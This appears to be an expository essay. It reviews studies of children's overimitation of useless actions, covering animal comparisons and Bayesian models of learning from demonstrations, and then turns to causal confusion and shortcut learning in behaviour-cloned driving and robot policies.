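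All these children had seen the box open without the useless steps, so a mistaken belief that the steps were needed does not explain why it mattered which adult stayed. But McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, noticed that the adult who stayed also handed over the box, so the children may have used the method of whoever gave it to them. McGuigan and colleagues varied who handed over the box in a version for adults, and found that it made no difference who stayed.

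Other results also fit affiliation. Children copy more after watching a scene in which someone is left out of a group. In Marsh's experiment, children copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless steps from a person in the room and 1.2 from a video. But when the demonstrator looked up at the child just before the useless step, the younger children copied no more than usual and the older ones copied less. Both affiliation and natural pedagogy, the theory that eye contact marks an action as worth learning, predict more copying. Marsh and colleagues suggest that the look may have made the older children think about what the step was for.

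Nguyen, Tunçgenç and colleagues (2025), in *Motor synchrony, social learning and closeness in group play settings*, tried to create closeness directly. Each of 75 preschoolers was meant to clap and tap in time with one experimenter while a second experimenter kept a different beat. Both experimenters then showed the child how to get a toy fish out of a box, each with a different useless step. The children did not favour the first experimenter's step. They also did not choose to sit closer to her or give her more stickers, and recordings of their movements showed they had not kept time well. Since the game did not create closeness, the experiment provides little evidence about whether closeness increases copying.

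The biggest problem for the affiliation explanation is that children copy even when no one is there to notice, as they did in the experiments by Horner and Whiten and by Lyons and colleagues. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of copying among both children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. People might still copy out of a general habit of doing as others do, but that is different from wanting to befriend a particular demonstrator.

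### Copying first and thinking later

Each explanation fits some of the results, so Hanna Schleihauf and Stefanie Hoehl combine them. They propose that children copy some steps quickly and without thinking, but think about others before deciding whether to copy them. Pressing a button on a box resembles actions that usually work, so a child copies it without asking what it does. Clapping before opening the box clearly has nothing to do with opening it, so a child wonders why anyone would do it, and may then copy it for social reasons. Children also stop and think when they see an easier solution.

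Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this with 89 children aged about five and a half. Most of them first coloured pictures with three experimenters. One experimenter tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the helper or the culprit got a marble out of a transparent box after four useless steps: clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a rod against her palm and pressing a button. After the child took a turn alone, the other woman got a marble out without the useless steps, and the child tried again.

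If children copy at first without thinking, they should copy the culprit as much as the helper. They should care who performed the useless steps only after seeing the quick solution. The table gives the average number of useless steps, out of four, that the children performed.

| Who showed the useless steps | First turn | After the quick solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Culprit | 1.61 | 0.97 |
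| Nobody | 0.60 | not tested |

Copying fell sharply in both groups once the children had seen the quick solution. Schleihauf and Hoehl emphasize that children who had learned from the helper still performed more of the useless steps than children who had seen no demonstration, while those who had learned from the culprit did not reliably do so. But the helper and culprit groups did not differ reliably on either turn, and the drop was not reliably steeper in either group. The gap between them was larger on the first turn, when the theory predicts no gap, than on the second. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an easier solution makes children reconsider, but gives little support to the idea that they then start to care about the demonstrator's character.

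The kind of step made a much clearer difference. On the first turn, 45 of the 61 children who had seen a demonstration pressed the button, but only ten clapped. Of the 28 children who had seen no demonstration, three pressed the button and none clapped. The lever is less informative because half of the children without a demonstration pushed it anyway.

Schleihauf and Hoehl argue that purely social explanations cannot easily account for this, since a child who wants to please a demonstrator or follow a rule could just as well clap. But children may see the button as part of the procedure for the box and the clapping as the woman's own habit. They may sort actions this way before deciding which ones a norm covers.

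### When children leave steps out

Circumstances have a large effect on what children copy, which would be surprising if children believed that every deliberate action was necessary. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, estimated that about 60% of overimitation studies had used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box, in which the same tool performs the useless and the useful steps. They gave French and Serbian children a jar with a small bucket inside, a pipe cleaner and a piece of string. Children who failed to get the bucket out saw an adult put the string round the jar, which did nothing, and then bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. Only a third of them copied the step with the string.

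*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues, 2021) compared one tool with two in 131 children aged nine and ten. Some saw an adult make a useless loop at one end of the pipe cleaner and a hook at the other, while the rest saw the step with the string. The children copied the loop more than the string step. The number of tools may not be the reason, because bending a loop also looks a lot like bending a hook. Children who had failed at the task beforehand copied more than those who had solved it. Whether the adult smiled made no difference.

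Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that children copied useless steps less when the steps had a material cost. This is difficult to explain if children are sure that a step is necessary, because they would have to accept the cost to get the result. It makes sense if they see the step as a convention, since people often set a convention aside when following it would do harm. It would also make sense if children thought the step might be necessary, because a higher cost would make them more willing to risk skipping it. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against automatic copying than it is for norms over every kind of causal belief.

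Flynn and Smith found in an experiment that time pressure can also reduce copying. When Want and Harris showed three-year-olds an unhelpful action only once and followed it with "Oops", the children learned from the demonstration but left that action out. Horner and Whiten point out that their demonstrator performed the useless steps three times before the child's first turn and never suggested they were mistakes.

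### Bonobos, orangutans and dogs

Researchers often describe overimitation as uniquely human. Clay and Tennie found that no bonobo copied a useless action, while the great majority of children did. Schleihauf and Hoehl report that orangutans also drop steps they recognize as useless.

However, an animal that rarely copies actions can leave out a useless step without recognizing that it is useless. In an older experiment by Call and Tomasello, demonstrators showed orangutans the lever movements that released food from an opaque box, but the orangutans did not copy even these useful movements and failed to get the food. Horner and Whiten suspect that the movements were too small or too similar to tell apart. The chimpanzees on Ngamba Island are more informative because the same animals used the top hole of the opaque box and then stopped when they could see inside.

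Dogs fall in between. In an experiment by Johnston, Holden and Santos, 75% of dogs and 54% of dingoes performed both a useless and a useful action on their first try at a puzzle box. About half still performed the useless one after four tries. The researchers took the decline as evidence that the animals do not overimitate. Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) object in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* that a dog looking at a lever from a distance may be unable to tell that it isn't connected to the lid.

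Huber and colleagues therefore separated the useless action from the food. A dog's owner got down on her hands and knees at a wall and touched a blue dot and a yellow dot with her nose. She then stood up, walked to a sliding door more than a metre away, got down again and pushed it open with her nose to reveal a piece of sausage. Other dogs saw the two actions in reverse order, or only one of them.

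Of the 45 dogs that saw their owner touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with two of the 15 that saw only the door. Eleven of the 45 touched both dots, and none of the other 15 did. But these dogs may just have been investigating where their owner had put her nose. Only two dogs touched the dots in the right order and pushed the door in the right direction.

If dogs copy useless actions and apes do not, the reason may be how dogs live. Pet dogs spend years learning to do what people want, even when the dogs see no sense in it, and the dogs with the most training copied more in this experiment. Huber and colleagues think a dog may treat the test as a social game. They did not test dogs with a stranger, which would have shown whether the bond with the owner matters.

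### Age and culture

Children copy useless steps more as they get older, even though they also learn more about objects. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues summarize studies that found the first signs of this copying at about 18 months, a steady rise between three and five years, and still more faithful copying in adults.

McGuigan and colleagues gave adults a box with five useless steps. Those who had seen two people perform the steps copied between 2.8 and 4.2 of them on average, depending on who stayed in the room. Those who had seen one person perform the steps and another leave them out copied only about one. In a second experiment, three of the four demonstrations included the useless steps, and copying rose back to about three steps. These adults had seen the box open without the steps, so they were probably following the majority.

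The experimenters then asked the same adults to check whether there was a reward in a second box, as if the study had ended. The adults almost stopped performing the useless steps, averaging 0.5 and 0.1 in the two groups. Lyons's preschoolers had kept performing them in much the same situation. Age may explain the difference, but the preschoolers had also never seen anyone open the puzzle objects without the useless steps.

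Children in many societies overimitate, though not all to the same extent or from the same age. In the Kalahari, researchers found it in Bushman children between two and 13, and it increased with age there too. Berl and Hewlett found it only from age seven in children without formal schooling. School is probably not the whole explanation, since two-year-olds in other places overimitate before starting school. Children in Western cities do not always copy the most. In one comparison, children in Borroloola, in northern Australia, copied more faithfully than children in Brisbane.

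### Can copying a useless step be reasonable?

Someone who does not know what a step is for can still weigh the time or effort of performing it against the risk of leaving it out. Let p be the chance that the step matters, L the loss from leaving out a step that matters, and c the time or effort of performing it. Copying is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than c. If a step takes two seconds and a failed attempt would waste a minute, the step is worth copying when the chance that it matters is greater than one in 30.

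The chimpanzees' behaviour fits this well. With the opaque box, the top hole might have mattered and trying it took almost no effort, but with the clear box they could see that it led nowhere. Children who have just failed at a task have more reason to doubt their own understanding than those who have solved it, and they copy more. When copying means a material loss, c is higher and children copy less.

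Even with a clear box, a child cannot see every possible reason for a step. The child can see that the rod hits a barrier, but not whether the step keeps the box from wearing out or is simply how people here open boxes. Adults wash their hands before a meal, for example, without any visible effect on the food. A child who copied only steps with visible effects would miss much of what adults know.

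Some researchers think that children copy everything at first and later drop what turns out to be unnecessary. One weakness of this policy is that a child who always includes the useless step always succeeds, so never finds out that the box opens without it. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, children showed no sign of giving up the useless step at the top hole over six turns. To find out that it was unnecessary, they would have had to skip it once or see someone else skip it, as happened with the children who were shown the direct way to the marbles.

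A reasonable learner should also copy more from someone who knows more. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’* describes a test of this with children aged four to seven. They saw one person open a box inefficiently and another open it more efficiently. Some children first learned that only the inefficient demonstrator had been taught how to use the box. This increased copying of the inefficient demonstrator, as did an opaque box, but only among six- and seven-year-olds.

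Younger children seem to be less discriminating. Lyons's preschoolers copied the experimenter even though he had performed a series of silly actions in front of them during training. This may have been reasonable, because he had only been silly with jars and boxes that the children already understood. They had no evidence that he was wrong about the unfamiliar objects, and he may still have seemed to know more about those than they did. A learner can also compare demonstrations to see whether success ever comes without a particular step, which Buchsbaum and colleagues tested with four-year-olds.

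## Which steps matter? Four-year-olds and the statistics of repeated demonstrations

Someone making a peanut butter sandwich might wipe her hands on a paper towel before opening the jar. An observer who sees this only once can't tell whether the wiping helps. After watching her make a few more sandwiches, the observer may notice that she always turns the lid anticlockwise but only sometimes wipes her hands, and that the jar opens either way. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) use this example in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* to introduce an experiment on whether preschoolers learn from such variation. Most earlier experiments on copying could not test this, because the demonstrator performed the useless steps every time.

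### Three patterns of evidence

The experiment included 81 children, who were four and a half on average. An experimenter showed each child a rubbery ball or a stuffed toy. She said she knew it played music, but she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as squishing the toy, pulling it and shaking it. She did each sequence twice, named the actions as she went, and sounded pleased when music played and disappointed when it didn't. The music was actually remote-controlled.

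Twenty-seven children saw each of the three patterns of evidence. In the table, each letter stands for one action, and the last four columns show how many children did each thing when their turn came.

| Pattern | Music played after | No music after | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only B, then C | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC" | ABC, three times | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
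| "BC" | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| "C" | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

In the "BC" pattern, the first action of the successful sequences varies, but B and C always follow. Only 37% of the children who saw this pattern copied a whole successful sequence, compared with 74% of those who saw the "ABC" pattern. Seven children in the "BC" group did just B and C, although they had never seen anyone do those two actions without another action first.

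The "C" pattern tests whether children who see three different sequences work get confused and act at random, sometimes doing B and C by chance. It has the same actions as the "BC" pattern, but music follows every time. None of the children who saw it did only B and C, while eight did only C, the action that came last in every sequence.

A drop this large in whole-sequence copying, from 20 children to ten, would happen by chance only about once in 100 times. The rise in children who did only B and C, from one to seven, is less certain. It is significant among the children who did either that or a whole sequence, but borderline when all 54 are counted. More than a third of the children who saw the "BC" or "C" pattern did something else, such as BEC, which Buchsbaum and colleagues attribute to a mix of exploration and mistakes.

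Because the experimenter named every action, a child could have followed her words without looking closely at her hands. The experiment therefore shows which steps children keep, but not how closely they copy the form of each one.

### The model, worked by hand

Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the children with a Bayesian model, which calculates how strongly someone should believe each possible explanation after seeing the evidence. Each explanation is a list of the sequences that cause music. The list can include sequences the child has seen and the endings of those sequences, so if ABC is followed by music, the possible causes are ABC, BC and C. Under each explanation, music follows whenever someone performs a listed sequence, even if they do something else first.

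The calculation starts with a prior, which is how likely each hypothesis is before any demonstration. Each candidate sequence has some chance of being on the list:

chance = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q) × e^(−b(n − 2)))

Here n is the number of actions in the sequence. A low q means the child expects few ways of making the toy play. A b above zero means the child expects longer sequences to be the causes, because adults don't usually do things for no reason. The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were q = 0.1 and b = 1.4. With these values, the chance that a sequence makes the toy play is 0.31 for three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one.

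After each demonstration, the model drops every hypothesis that the result contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 100%. In the "ABC" pattern, the first demonstration, ABC with music, leaves ABC, BC and C as possible causes. The second, DEC without music, rules out C, because the sequence ended in C and no music played. It also rules out EC and DEC. A later demonstration, EDC without music, rules out EDC and DC in the same way. Only ABC and BC are left, and at least one of them must be a cause.

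| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Belief after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ABC is the only cause | 0.31 × 0.90 = 0.279 | 74% |
| BC is the only cause | 0.69 × 0.10 = 0.069 | 18% |
| Both are causes | 0.31 × 0.10 = 0.031 | 8% |

The model then samples a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and produces one of the sequences on that hypothesis's list. It produces ABC 78% of the time (74% plus half of the 8%) and BC the other 22%. The children were more cautious, since only one of the 21 who did either sequence did BC.

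With the "BC" pattern, if BC doesn't cause the music, then ABC, DBC and EBC must all be separate causes. One short cause is a simpler explanation than three long ones, so the model's probability that BC is a cause rises to 79%, from 26% with the "ABC" pattern. The model produces BC 49% of the time. Among the children who did either BC or a whole successful sequence, 41% did BC.

The model also helps explain overimitation. After seeing ABC work just once, it copies all three actions 74% of the time, because it assumes adults are unlikely to waste effort. Seeing ABC work again changes nothing, because every remaining hypothesis already predicted that it would. So if a demonstrator taps a box and then opens it, repeating the sequence gives a child no more evidence about whether the tap matters. To find out, the child needs to see whether the box opens when someone leaves out the tap.

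The model chooses actions in an odd way. A child who only wants music can be sure of getting it by copying a whole successful sequence, whichever pattern the child has seen. With the "BC" pattern, doing only B and C has about a one in five chance of failing under the model, and saves only a squish. The seven children who took this shortcut may have been testing what they thought was the cause, rather than choosing the surest way to get music. If so, a child who copies the extra step may believe just as strongly that it is unnecessary, but see no reason to risk leaving it out.

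The model's predictions matched the children's behaviour closely, with a correlation of 0.93, but Buchsbaum and colleagues had chosen q and b to fit these same children. They also had only one response from each child, so they could not tell whether individual children were weighing several hypotheses or some copied everything and others didn't.

### A demonstrator who says she is teaching

In a second experiment, 27 more children saw the "BC" pattern, but this time the experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how it works." She said she would show them some things that made the toy play music and some that didn't, and she reacted as if she had expected each result.

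| What the experimenter said | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only B, then C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know how the toy worked | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| She was showing how it worked | 14 | 0 | 13 |

Buchsbaum and colleagues conclude that children are more likely to overimitate a teacher. The clearest change was that no child who saw the teacher took the shortcut, a difference that chance would produce only about once in 100 times. The number of children who copied the whole sequence rose from ten to 14, which could easily be chance. The children who saw the ignorant experimenter also came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not assigned children to the two versions at random.

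The experimenter now knew how the toy worked and was also trying to teach, so two things had changed at once. The ignorant experimenter had suggested trying things to see what worked, which may have encouraged children to experiment.

### Why a teacher's choice is evidence

In the first version of the model, the demonstrator's actions are random, so only their results are informative. In the second version, the learner also considers why she chose those actions. A helpful teacher should choose the demonstrations most likely to lead the learner to the right hypothesis.

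Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) use a simpler version of this model in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*. In a simplified example, an adult turns a dial and pulls a lever, and a sticker comes out of a box. Suppose a child thinks it is just as likely that both actions are needed as that the lever alone is enough. Suppose the child also assumes that an adult who knows how the box works only shows sequences of actions that work.

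If the adult is reading a clipboard and doesn't notice what she is doing, the child can't learn anything from her choice of actions. The child should still think there is a 50% chance that the dial is needed.

If the demonstrator knows how the box works and just wants a sticker, she has only one option when both actions are needed. When the lever is enough, she can use the lever alone or the dial and the lever, and is equally likely to do either. The child saw her use both, which is twice as likely if both are needed, so the chance that the dial matters rises to 67%.

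A teacher has more reason to leave out the dial if it does nothing, because pulling the lever alone would prove that the lever is enough. Using both would leave the child thinking there is a 50% chance that the dial is needed. If the teacher chooses between these demonstrations in proportion to how strongly each would make the child believe the truth, she uses both only one time in three when the dial does nothing. A child who sees her use both should therefore put the chance that the dial is needed at 75%. If the teacher expects the child to reason this way, the figure rises to 83%, and it approaches certainty as each keeps allowing for the other's reasoning.

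The same argument applies to the musical toy. If B and C had been enough, a teacher could have shown only those two, but she always did three actions. With q and b unchanged, the model predicts the shift towards whole sequences. Its correlation with the children's behaviour was 0.99, although a high correlation is easier to get when there are few types of response to predict.

Trusting a teacher can also lead children to miss what the teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) use the same kind of model to argue that teaching limits the possibilities a child considers. In their experiment, children who had been taught one thing a toy could do explored it less and found fewer of its other functions. Exploring less is reasonable if a helpful teacher would have mentioned those functions.

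### Toddlers, monkeys and confident adults

Tecwyn and colleagues tested whether younger children reason about teachers in the same way. They showed 42 toddlers, aged 18 to 30 months, two actions on puzzle boxes that gave out stickers. Only the second action was necessary. The demonstrator was reading a clipboard, working the box for herself, or calling the child by name and making eye contact. In one session both actions were on the same box, and in another the first action was on a separate box.

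The toddlers did the first action before only 12% of their successes, compared with 67% for three- to five-year-olds on the same task. They did it less often when it was on a separate box, so they had some idea of what could plausibly cause what. Whether the adult was teaching made no reliable difference.

This is a problem for natural pedagogy, the theory that infants are prepared from the start to learn from adults who address them. But the toddlers copied the first action so rarely that any effect of teaching would have been hard to see. They had also learned in an earlier session that a single action could produce a sticker. The modelling is inconclusive too, because a model in which the learner recognises teaching fitted the results almost as well as a model in which the learner doesn't.

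Another experiment suggests that toddlers can rely too much on a teacher. Marno and Csibra (2015), in *Toddlers Favor Communicatively Presented Information over Statistical Reliability in Learning about Artifacts*, showed 18-month-olds one method that worked two times in three and another that worked one time in three. The toddlers tended to choose the less reliable method if the adult using it had addressed them. The adult's signals may have had more effect in this experiment because the toddlers had to choose between two methods rather than remember a sequence.

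Older children seem to weigh a person's claims against the evidence. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) describes a 2016 experiment by Bridgers and colleagues with four-year-olds and a machine that two blocks could activate. One adult claimed to know which block was better, while another only guessed. When the children saw evidence against an adult's choice, they almost never chose the guesser's block, but they chose the block favored by the adult who claimed to know about half the time. This experiment separates claimed knowledge from teaching better than the one with the musical toy did.

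Children may find it harder to learn from seeing someone else being taught. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'*, six- and seven-year-olds scored 3.2 out of 6 for copying useless steps on an opaque box when the inefficient demonstrator had been taught, and 2.3 when nobody had been taught. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the teaching had no effect.

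Ishikawa and Itakura (2024) argue in *The development of social learning* that cues such as eye contact help infants learn but matter less as children grow older, while children keep choosing reliable people to learn from. This seems to contradict the finding that preschoolers respond to teaching more than toddlers do. Both could be true if eye contact mainly attracts an infant's attention, while an older child also considers why a knowledgeable person chose the actions they demonstrated.

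Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, compared 39 three- to five-year-olds with 21 capuchin monkeys on the two-action task. Communicative cues and the plausibility of the first action affected copying in both species. But the researchers think perhaps only the children understood the cues as a sign that someone was teaching them.

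### Steps that have nothing to do with the toy

The model can explain why a child copies a step that might be necessary, but it is less able to explain why children copy a step they know does nothing. In Schleihauf and Hoehl's experiment, children still performed about one useless step on average after seeing someone get the marble without any. Children tested by Marsh and colleagues copied steps they considered silly.

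Overimitation also doesn't depend on teaching. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, 84 of 100 people who watched a demonstration without knowing they were in an experiment copied at least some of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 who saw no demonstration. The model can account for some of this, because an action can suggest that a step is necessary even if it isn't meant as a lesson. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes another study in which five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult addressed them.

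Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that a child who sees someone repeat an action with no physical effect may conclude that it has a social purpose. The child is still reasoning about why the adult chose the action, but now considers that it might be a custom. This would connect the model to explanations based on norms, but the experiments with the musical toy did not test the suggestion.

Children don't seem to copy a useless step just because many people perform it. Evans et al. (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed the useless step, and found that four- to six-year-olds did not follow the majority when most demonstrators included it. This fits the model, in which a single success without the step shows that it isn't needed, however many people perform it.

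Other people's approval can change which actions children copy. Evans, Burdett and colleagues (2021), in *When does it pay to follow the crowd?*, showed four- and six-year-olds a majority using an inefficient method and a minority using an efficient one. The children mostly copied the minority when onlookers watched neutrally, but copied the majority when the onlookers approved of it and disapproved of the minority. Approval isn't evidence about how an object works. To account for its effect, the model would have to include a reward besides the music or the sticker, and a step could then be worth copying even if the child were certain that it did nothing.

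## Machines that copy recorded actions and mistake their causes

A child watching someone play with a musical toy can wonder why she chose those actions. A policy trained by behaviour cloning has only the recorded observations and actions to go on. Training searches for the policy π that maximises

log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₂) + … + log π(aₙ | oₙ)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after observation o. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best policy is the one most likely to have chosen all the recorded actions. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the probability was 1%.

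Nothing in this sum refers to a result. If the recordings show a woman opening jars, the policy gains as much from predicting that she will scratch her nose as from predicting the twist that frees the lid. Even so, behaviour cloning is the most widely used way to learn from recordings alone, according to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

### Small errors that add up

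A policy's actions affect its next input, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one. If a car steers slightly too far left, its camera shows the road from an angle that is rare in recordings of good drivers. The policy has few examples of how to get back, so its next error is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Their result, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

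J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is the number of steps in the task. J(π) and J(π*) are the expected total costs of the policy and the demonstrator, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encounters.

The square arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil every later step, adding a cost of up to T. If ε is one in 1,000, the policy's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to 10 on a task of 100 steps and by up to 40 on a task of 200 steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the differences would be 0.1 and 0.2.

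This is a worst case, although some tasks reach it. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy act while an expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation. These new pairs are added to the training data, the policy is retrained, and the cycle repeats. The data then include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The extra error grows only in proportion to T if an expert who took over after a mistake could recover quickly. But DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training.

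Foster and colleagues show that the performance gap between learner and demonstrator need not grow with the square of T, even without such an expert. They consider a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a policy that uses one rule for every time step. With the logarithmic objective above, the gap then grows at most in proportion to T. The proof assumes that the learner has access to a policy that acts exactly as the demonstrator does, and the guarantee is weak when there are few recordings. They still expect behaviour cloning to be unstable in practice, and they think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

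### The light on the dashboard

One reason for the instability is that a policy can predict the demonstrator's actions very well from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the policy that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the brake light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

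An example with invented numbers shows why training doesn't catch the mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light follows the pedal by a tenth of a second. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong for only two of the 600 pictures each minute, one just after she presses the pedal and one just after she releases it, so it is right 99.7% of the time. A rule based on pedestrians that gets the start and end of braking wrong by half a second each is right 98.3% of the time, so training favours the light. But when the policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, and the light never comes on.

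Testing the policy on recordings it did not train on won't reveal the problem, because the light and the brake go together in those recordings too.

Extra information, such as the car's speed, its recent path or a policy's memory of earlier pictures, can make the policy worse by revealing the driver's last action. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so her last action is a good predictor of her next one. Once the policy is driving, though, the last action is its own, and it doesn't indicate what a good driver would do next.

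De Haan and colleagues tested this with a simulated car in a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action as part of the input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they were better at predicting the actions in demonstrations they had not trained on, but scored worse when they played.

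The researchers added that number themselves, so the tests show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. They also cite a more natural case, an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, would have made its predictions on new demonstrations worse. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the policy was copying its own past actions, so causal confusion is a plausible but unproven explanation.

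### Experiments to find the real causes

One standard way to look for the real causes in recordings is to check whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the learner knows what happened a moment earlier. When de Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, the two real causes looked as irrelevant as the misleading cue. The past almost completely determined all three variables, so none of them improved the prediction.

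Their remedy therefore has the learner experiment:

1. Separate the observation into factors, such as the position of the ball and the number in the corner. For the Atari games, a second network compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network to act on any subset of the factors. With 30 factors there are more than a billion subsets, so training hides a random selection each time and tells the network which ones are missing.
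3. Let the network play with different factors hidden, and estimate from the total scores which factors help and which do harm. Alternatively, ask an expert what to do in the situations where the different versions disagree most.

Using the scores, the method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. Within tens of attempts, it did nearly as well as policies that were not given the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched such policies when they used the same compressed screens, and in Enduro it did better than a policy with no remedy. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking an expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but didn't work in the Atari games.

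The version that uses scores goes beyond copying actions, because a score measures how well an attempt turned out, which the recorded actions do not show. The learner must be able to fail safely, which is easy in Pong but hard on a road. The method also depends on separating the factors cleanly. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs together, the score after consulting an expert fell from −140 to −165.

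Later remedies mostly deal with narrower versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action, which allows a simpler method that needs no trials during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies a task's starting conditions to find out which factors the policy can safely ignore, and applies this method to two simple control tasks.

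Ignoring a cue can also mean giving up useful information. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that use the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind changes. The causal methods leave the compass out, so the robot has to navigate without direct information about which way it is facing.

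### Large robot policies and their shortcuts

Each of de Haan's networks learned a single task. Many current robot policies start from a network that already handles images and language, and then train on recordings of many robots, rooms and tasks. One might expect such varied recordings to share few misleading cues.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three of these policies consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The collection combines smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, so the background often identifies the task and a policy can select it without using the instruction.

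Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem on a real robot arm with π0, a large pretrained policy. They trained it further on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and of a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it tended to carry out the first instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with such new pairings. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped using the camera position to choose its task. Adding artificially generated views from the other position instead raised success to 55%.

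More varied data can also make things worse if a cue, such as camera position, doesn't vary independently of the task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. One policy's success in new combinations of task and position fell to zero, because each view now identified a single task.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the closest recent parallel to the brake light. It tested three recent policies, including π0.5, the successor to π0. In one simulated task, every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries, so a single burger was always visible just before the fries were packed. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and packed the fries, although the instruction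 had not changed. In the demonstrations, the single burger, like the brake light, was an effect of the operator's earlier action.

The same team trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a real arm. Half of them showed the arm putting a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. If the mangosteen was missing, the arm packed the lemon and then grasped at the air where the mangosteen should have been. These tests show that the policies were still misled by a regularity in a small set of new demonstrations, despite extensive earlier training. They don't show what would happen if the new demonstrations were more varied.

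In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues still described causal confusion as a hazard, because each known case had needed its own fix and nobody had shown that a fix for one case worked for another. *What Matters, When?* (2026) also describes sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the scene as an unsolved problem in large pretrained policies.

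Guo and colleagues added a small network that learns from a human operator to correct π0.5's actions. In a simulated task of placing a pad on a target, the correction raised π0.5's success rate from 57.5% to 95%. Success fell to 40% when the small network could also see the action π0.5 was about to take. With this extra input, the network could cancel π0.5's action and learn the whole task itself, but it had too few examples to do this well. As in the driving example, more information made the result worse, but for a slightly different reason. The size of a correction does depend on the action it corrects, whereas the light has no influence on a driver's braking.

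Guo and colleagues also mention one paper that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the failure to the change in situations that occurs once a policy's own actions determine its inputs. The two explanations are hard to separate because a wrong cue does no harm until that change occurs, but they call for different remedies. Hiding the cue may be enough if the cue is the problem, whereas a policy that fails because the situations are unfamiliar needs examples of them, as in DAgger.

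### A wrong cue and a useless step

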